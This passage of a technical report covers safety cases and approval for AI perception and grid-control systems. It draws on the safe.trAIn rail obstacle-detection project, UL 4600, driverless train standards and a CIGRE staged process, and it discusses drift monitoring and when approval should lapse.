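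R4 wouldn't have helped much either. The operators had limits, so their state didn't look unknown. But the limits were too close to the point where plants disconnect, and some plants didn't behave as the studies behind the schedule assumed. Even if someone had recognised this at the first disconnection, there were 24 seconds left, not 30 minutes. A switching program should therefore treat assumptions about other companies' equipment as operating conditions and monitor them. It could compare the reactive power that each station absorbs with the amount in its model, and keep a wider margin when they differ.

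### The rules the panel wants to change

Red Eléctrica blamed power stations that disconnected wrongly or broke the voltage rules. The panel, which did not assign liability, found no single root cause. The factors it listed include the high Spanish voltage limit and the manually operated reactors as well as the generators. The panel's explanation is more convincing, because a grid has too little margin if it fails when some plants don't meet their requirements.

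The panel's recommendations follow the chain of events. Operators should keep to the common European voltage range and remove national deviations from it, Enlit reports. Generators should respond to voltage as it changes, and their protection settings, including those of small units such as rooftop solar, should suit the grid's needs. Defence plans should cover fast voltage changes. The panel also wants more phasor measurement units because, according to Digital Substation, there were too few to reconstruct the oscillations fully.

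In June 2025, before the final report on the Iberian blackout came out, the Spanish authorities changed the operating procedure on voltage so that renewable plants could help control it (PV Tech, *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*). By 30 October 2026, a year and a half after the blackout, plants with a capacity of 15 gigawatts had qualified to provide this service, 46% of the 32.5 gigawatts that could qualify (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*).

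Restarting the grid took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain. The panel recommends that power stations able to start without outside electricity be tested every three years or after significant changes to their voltage control or protection. In October 2026 Spain's regulator warned that the country's restoration process had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

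## Assembling the safety case and keeping it valid

An assessor needs to know how a system's operational design domain (ODD), sensor measurements, test results, operating record and fallback states fit together, and what follows if one of them is wrong. The developer applying for approval explains this in the safety case.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out false, such as "the train detects a person in time". Evidence is a test result, calculation or document that bears on the claim. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, including the assumptions behind that reasoning. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

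### A worked fragment and an objection

The developer of the regional train claims that, by day and at up to 60 km/h, the train detects a person on its track at least 230 metres ahead in at least 99 of 100 approaches. The train needs 230 metres to stop from 60 km/h. The figures here are illustrative.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The train can stop within 230 metres | Braking tests on the steepest permitted gradient | The rails are no more slippery than the ODD allows |
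| The sensors can resolve a person at 230 metres | Range measurements at 300 metres' visibility | The lenses are clean |
| The detector misses at most 1% of people the sensors can resolve | 600 staged approaches without a miss | The staged approaches resemble real ones |
| The train slows down when visibility falls too low | Tests of the visibility sensors | Fog doesn't hide between the sensors beside the line |

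The argument is that a train with all four properties detects people in time as often as claimed. The safety case also needs claims about the braking decision and about people who step onto the track less than 230 metres ahead of the train.

The third row's result is comfortable only if the 600 approaches were independent, in which case having no misses puts the miss rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. An assessor who reads the test report might find that the developer used 30 actors and drove towards each of them 20 times. If detection depends mostly on clothing and posture, repeating the approach adds little, and the test has only 30 independent cases, which are consistent with a detector that misses almost one person in ten.

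Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, and a good safety case records it along with the answer to it. The developer could run 300 new approaches, each with a different person, outfit and posture. If the detector missed none of them, that result would support the 1% claim better than the original 600 approaches did.

Recording objections matters because people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The official review found that those who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the danger.

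### The safe.trAIn project

The German project safe.trAIn, which produced the rail ODD specification, also built an example safety case for obstacle detection. According to Fraunhofer IKS, the project had 17 partners, including rail companies, technology suppliers, research institutes, and standards and testing organisations. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with about €23 million in funding from the German economics ministry.

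The project counted failures per encounter instead of per hour because regional trains rarely meet obstacles, as Marc Zeller's April 2025 keynote explains. Its 1% target refers to the share of real obstacles that the system misses (1 minus recall). The aim was to be "overall as good as driver". The system had to protect both people on the track and passengers, for whom a lorry or a landslide is the greater danger.

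*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes how the project built its argument. According to the paper, an earlier safety case for a car's pedestrian detector had grown huge even for a very restricted ODD, and it was still unclear whether the case was complete. The project therefore started from a list of known weaknesses of AI, which it called AI safety concerns, and set out to show that it had dealt with each one. The table groups all 22 concerns by the kind of evidence available.

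| Evidence | AI safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Measurements on the data | Biased data, inaccurate labels, insufficient representation, inappropriate splitting into training and test sets |
| Measurements on the model | Over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
| Reviews and documents | Inadequate ODD, inadequate performance requirements, insufficient documentation, too little transparency for stakeholders, untrustworthy data source, missing understanding of the data, poor design choices |
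| Software practice, hardware tests and field tests | Integration issues, hardware issues, operational data issues |
| No sufficient evidence | Gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in rare cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift |

Concept drift means that the right answer for a given input changes over time. Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss it because people won't evolve during the lifetime of a train. That is reasonable for people, but the detector must also recognise vehicles, whose shapes do change. The safety case should therefore list the absence of concept drift as an assumption that someone checks.

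### From a concern to a threshold

The team breaks each concern down into goals for the particular train, writes a verifiable requirement for each goal, and chooses a measurement or countermeasure to meet it. For example, the concern "inaccurate labels" could become the goal that test images have a label on every person beyond 200 metres. The requirement might be that a second team checks a random sample and finds no more than 1% of people without a label.

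That 1% limit for missing labels would be too generous, and it should be nearer 0.1%. The people whom labellers overlook are probably also hard for the detector to see, and the test doesn't count a miss if the person has no label. A detector with a measured miss rate of 1% could therefore actually miss about 2%, twice the project's target.

In this case the threshold follows from the safety target. For many other concerns, nobody knows how much a weakness in the model affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer accept that experts must then use judgement, and recommend that railway specialists, safety engineers and AI specialists set the thresholds together.

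Weiß and colleagues report developing only example safety cases, written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), for two AI components, one that finds the track and one that combines data from several sensors. The cases covered robustness, performance, data quality and transparency. But nobody had defined thresholds for the measurements, so the team could judge only qualitatively whether the measurements supported the claims. The team also found no established method for deciding how many measurements are enough.

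An average can hide groups of people whom a detector handles badly, so searching for these groups provides useful evidence. In one search, an image model labelled each pedestrian by attributes such as age and clothing, and software looked for combinations of attributes with unusually poor results. The search identified the five weakest groups in a public set of railway pictures. However, on real pictures the labels were much less reliable for clothing details and posture than for age and gender, so the search could miss people in dark coats or people lying down.

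Another test examined whether a network relied on the right features to recognise obstacles. It measured how strongly the concepts "person on the rails" and "vehicle on the rails" each influenced the network towards the answer "obstacle". Zeller's slides report identical scores for the two and conclude that the network was relying on context they shared. If that context is the track around the object, the network might miss a person who hides more of the track or stands where the track looks different. The slides also report that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting the scores, so an assessor couldn't tell whether this result is a pass.

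Finally, the project's testing organisations prepared what Fraunhofer IKS calls a conceptual assessment. It covers the approach, and no authority has used it to approve a train.

### The gaps in the safe.trAIn case

Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the evidence on four concerns is insufficient. One is the difference between synthetic and real images. Zeller and Schnitzer say methods exist for measuring it, but they know of no publication that shows it no longer matters, and the project couldn't show this either. Another is rare cases. To deal with them, developers need a way to find them within the ODD and a reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs, but the project couldn't demonstrate that it had dealt with this concern.

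According to the paper, the project did not address uncertainty as a safety concern. Zeller's keynote, however, mentions uncertainty estimates, partly built into the software that combines the detectors. These estimates help only if they are accurate, for example if about one in ten detections rated "90% certain" is wrong.

Data drift is a gradual change in what the sensors record. To handle it, the project would have needed software that detects new conditions and falling performance during operation. Such methods exist, but the project had not applied them to its train.

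These gaps weaken the project's strategy, which rests on five pillars: good processes, varied detectors, an understanding of why the system decides as it does, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. Strength in one pillar is supposed to compensate for weakness in another. But the simulated tests depend on closing the gap between simulated and real data, and the monitoring depends on detecting unfamiliar inputs and drift. The project lacked a reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs, so monitoring can't remove the doubts that testing leaves about rare cases.

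### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, dates from 2020, and most of its examples concern road vehicles. Much of it consists of prompts, which are topics that the applicant must address or, in many cases, justify omitting.

The applicant has to show that the sensors work throughout the ODD, that redundant sensors are redundant in practice, and that the system notices when a sensor's performance degrades. It has to justify the rates of misses and false alarms of the software that interprets the sensor data, and the variety of the data used to train that software. It also has to show that the product is safe within the ODD, and that it either can't leave the ODD or detects that it has left and reacts safely.

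Because no list of hazards is ever complete, the standard also requires the applicant to look for hazards that nobody has identified, both in testing and in service, and to correct the safety case when one turns up. The applicant must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits tied to particular claims. If a measurement crosses its limit, the claim is in doubt.

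UL 4600 sets no maximum miss rate or minimum number of test hours. A single limit could hardly suit all autonomous products, because a miss rate that is harmless for a delivery robot at walking pace could be deadly for a train. Deciding how much risk the public should accept is also a job for regulators. With a fixed limit, developers would also concentrate on the quantity it covers and might neglect whatever it leaves out.

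A thorough safety case can still describe an unsafe product. In the worked fragment, the prompts should lead someone to ask whether 30 actors are enough, but the standard does not specify whether missing one person in 100 is acceptable. A railway therefore has to supply its own limit, such as a tolerable hazard rate.

### A thought experiment with freight trains and metros

*Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, 2022) presents a design for a hypothetical driverless train controller and examines whether it could meet UL 4600. Existing rail standards could not cover the whole design. The paper cites an analysis which found that those standards expressly forbade AI software above SIL 1, whereas train protection is SIL 4.

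The design keeps AI out of every safety-critical decision except perception. Learned software may report an obstacle, a signal or the train's position, but a conventional program decides whether to brake. Engineers can certify that program under the existing rail standards, so UL 4600 has to cover only the learned part. Each perception function has two channels that work differently. If they fail or disagree for too long, the conventional program moves the train from normal to degraded operation, then to remote control or a driver on board.

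The paper identifies five hazards of running without a driver: an unseen obstacle, a wrong position, passengers still at the doors, a missed signal and an unnoticed fault in the train. It concludes that freight trains and metros with this design could be certified, and in places it includes trams. It excludes high-speed trains because obstacle detection had worked reliably only at speeds up to 120 km/h.

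Confining AI to perception is good advice, since it greatly reduces what the new argument has to prove. But the analysis does not fully support the conclusion that such trains are certifiable, because a standard without a pass mark can show only that a complete argument is possible. The authors acknowledge that real certification would need risk figures. Two of them later helped calculate such figures for the freight train design discussed earlier, which met its target only if its channels failed independently.

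The 120 km/h speed limit is also misleading because it ignores stopping distance. A freight train that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs almost 1,200 metres to stop from that speed, twice the range that safe.trAIn aimed for. Metros are a more plausible case, but most driverless metros on closed tracks don't need obstacle detection.

The ODD has a similar weakness. In normal operation, the train is supposed to run in any weather, day or night. The authors consider the ODD complete because the signalling system sends trains only onto permitted tracks, but this doesn't limit the weather on those tracks, such as fog. They also set aside monitoring of the train's own condition because it was unclear how to specify adequate performance. A driver notices the sound of a breaking rail, and a certified train would need some other way to detect it.

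### A staged process for grid control

*Towards Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Grid Control* (Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues, 2026), a paper for CIGRE, the international association of power system engineers, proposes approving AI in three stages. The stages are specifying the requirements, developing the system offline, and operating it online under supervision. A project must meet criteria at the end of each stage before it may enter the next.

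The paper names regulatory and technical barriers to using AI in critical infrastructure. Ten of its thirteen authors had described them in more detail a year earlier in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik*, a study for the German electrical engineering association VDE. In it, Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues (2025) complain that the EU's AI Act defines AI so broadly that it covers much ordinary software, and that its documentation requirements are open to interpretation. They also list scarce or poor data, limited communication links to substations, lack of experience and expertise, and control-room staff who don't trust the AI's output.

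Both works use the example of software that chooses settings for protection relays, such as the current at which a relay disconnects a line. In the German study, a partly random search algorithm proposes the settings, so they may differ each time it runs. Engineers test them by simulating faults all over the grid and checking that the right relays trip. They choose these simulations before anyone develops the algorithm, so the test doesn't depend on how the algorithm works.

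A great advantage of many grid applications is that an assessor can check each answer without understanding the program that produced it, which isn't possible for a camera network that reports a clear track. The N-1 check on the line-switching program works the same way, but it has to finish in seconds, whereas relay engineers may have days for theirs. Both checks are only as good as the model of the grid, which was wrong about some power stations before the Iberian blackout.

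The process produces test records, which are less than a safety case. They show that a program met its requirements, but the process doesn't require anyone to argue that those requirements were the right ones. Stiasny and colleagues do ask for a thorough risk assessment when the requirements are written, and a developer could turn that into the top level of a safety case.

There is little sign that any grid operator has published a safety case for an AI controller. Villasanti, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Special Report for SC D2*, summarise 33 papers on decision support for grids from CIGRE's 2026 session, and none of the summaries mentions such a safety case. This is weak evidence, since each summary is a few lines long and a company may keep its safety case private. Most of the papers concern forecasting, monitoring or data management, where a safety case is less needed. The closest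 equivalent in grid practice may be the file that a North American owner submits for review of a remedial action scheme.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

A safety case describes the system and its surroundings on the day of approval. Haxthausen and colleagues give examples of how a railway's surroundings change afterwards: bushes grow, the authorities ban an effective weedkiller, or a town puts up noise barriers, and the line no longer looks as it did in the training images. People can also start to trick the system deliberately, for example by shining a lamp at a switched-off signal. A railway can quickly warn its drivers about such a trick, but a neural network may need new data, training, tests and approval.

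A small fleet has too few misses for counting them to reveal falling performance. If two trains run 10,000 hours a year between them and meet a person every 1,000 hours, they have ten encounters a year. If the miss rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected number of misses would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, too small a change to detect. Even 1,000 such trains would have only about four misses a month before the change and eight after it. An alarm set at nine misses a month would fail to sound in the first month after the change more than half the time.

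Detection distance reveals a change sooner, because every encounter provides a measurement. If a train usually first detects people at 320 metres, give or take 40, ten encounters are enough to show that the average has fallen to 280. The detector still meets the 230-metre requirement, so the railway has time to act. The railway can get measurements even faster by placing a dummy beside a depot track that every train passes each morning. Tracking the distance at which the cameras recognise familiar signals would reveal a dirty or misaligned lens, but not a network that has become worse at recognising people.

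Grids change as well. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that a model can become unreliable when the relationships it learned from past data no longer match the grid. A new solar plant or a different control setting could cause this. The grid's owner usually knows about such changes in advance and can test the model on the new configuration before it goes live, but a railway operator gets no notice of changes such as a bush growing.

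### Which changes need a fresh assessment

The tree structure of a safety case shows which claims depend on a changed part. One workable scheme for the regional train would be:

| Change | What the developer should repeat |
|---|---|
| A lower speed limit | Nothing, if the existing evidence covers the lower speed |
| A replacement camera of the same model | Alignment and range checks |
| A new type of camera | Range tests, staged approaches and tests for joint misses |
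| A retrained detector | The final test on unseen data and tests for joint misses |
| Snow added to the ODD | Hazard analysis and every test that depends on weather |

Upgrading to a better camera can make the detector perform worse if the new camera renders colours or contrast differently, because every image then differs slightly from those the network was trained on.

Retraining needs particular care because it can introduce new failures even when average performance improves. Suppose the old version misses 10 of 1,000 recorded approaches and the new one misses 8. If the old version detected the person in 6 of those 8, the new one has lost an ability that the safety case relied on, and the assessor should see all six cases before accepting the new version.

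Software can regenerate much of the evidence after each change. The safe.trAIn team built an automated process that retrains a model, tests it and files the results for the safety case. People still have to do the reviews and some measurements, and the process can't replace an independent assessor.

Stiasny and colleagues are stricter about grids. Once a model has passed its tests, the developer freezes it so that it doesn't learn in service. If it behaves badly in an unforeseen situation, the developer has to correct the requirements and tests as well as retrain the model on that case, because the existing tests failed to reveal the problem.

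NERC's cybersecurity standards already require North American grid companies to control changes to important computer systems, and the technical report on energy internet systems recommends applying the same controls to AI. This would record who changed a model and when, but it would not show whether the new model makes better decisions.

Under the common safety method, a European rail company deciding whether a change is significant must consider, among other things, how novel and complex the change is and any recent changes it judged insignificant. Those earlier changes matter for learned software because twenty small updates, each of which barely alters a detector, can together produce one that no assessor has examined.

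### When approval should lapse

Before service begins, the railway and the authority should agree on which measurements would end or restrict the approval. Otherwise they will have to argue about the limit after an incident, when the railway is under pressure to keep trains running.

In the worked fragment, the claim limits how many misses are acceptable in service. If the developer has answered the objection about the actors, all 600 approaches count, with no misses. If the trains then meet 100 people in service and miss two, the developer can still be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. A third miss raises the upper confidence limit to 1.1%, and the claim no longer has the support that justified approval.

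A system with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would miss three or more of those 100 people about 8% of the time, so this rule will sometimes stop a train that meets its target. Those stops are acceptable because waiting for proof that the detector is bad would take more misses, and each one could kill someone.

Some claims should lapse after a single event. If the six channels in the freight train design fail independently, they should all miss the same obstacle only about once in 240 million encounters. One confirmed joint miss would be overwhelming evidence that their failures are not independent, and would invalidate the calculated hazard rate.

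For the line-switching program, the equivalent is an action that passed the N-1 check but left the grid unable to withstand the loss of a single component. Either the measurements or the model of the grid must have been wrong, so every other action that relied on the same measurements or model is now in doubt. The operator should restrict the program to making recommendations until someone has found the cause. Stiasny and colleagues therefore require a fallback that keeps the grid running without the AI model. If staff no longer practise switching by hand, the company will find it hard to withdraw the program, even when there is strong evidence against it.
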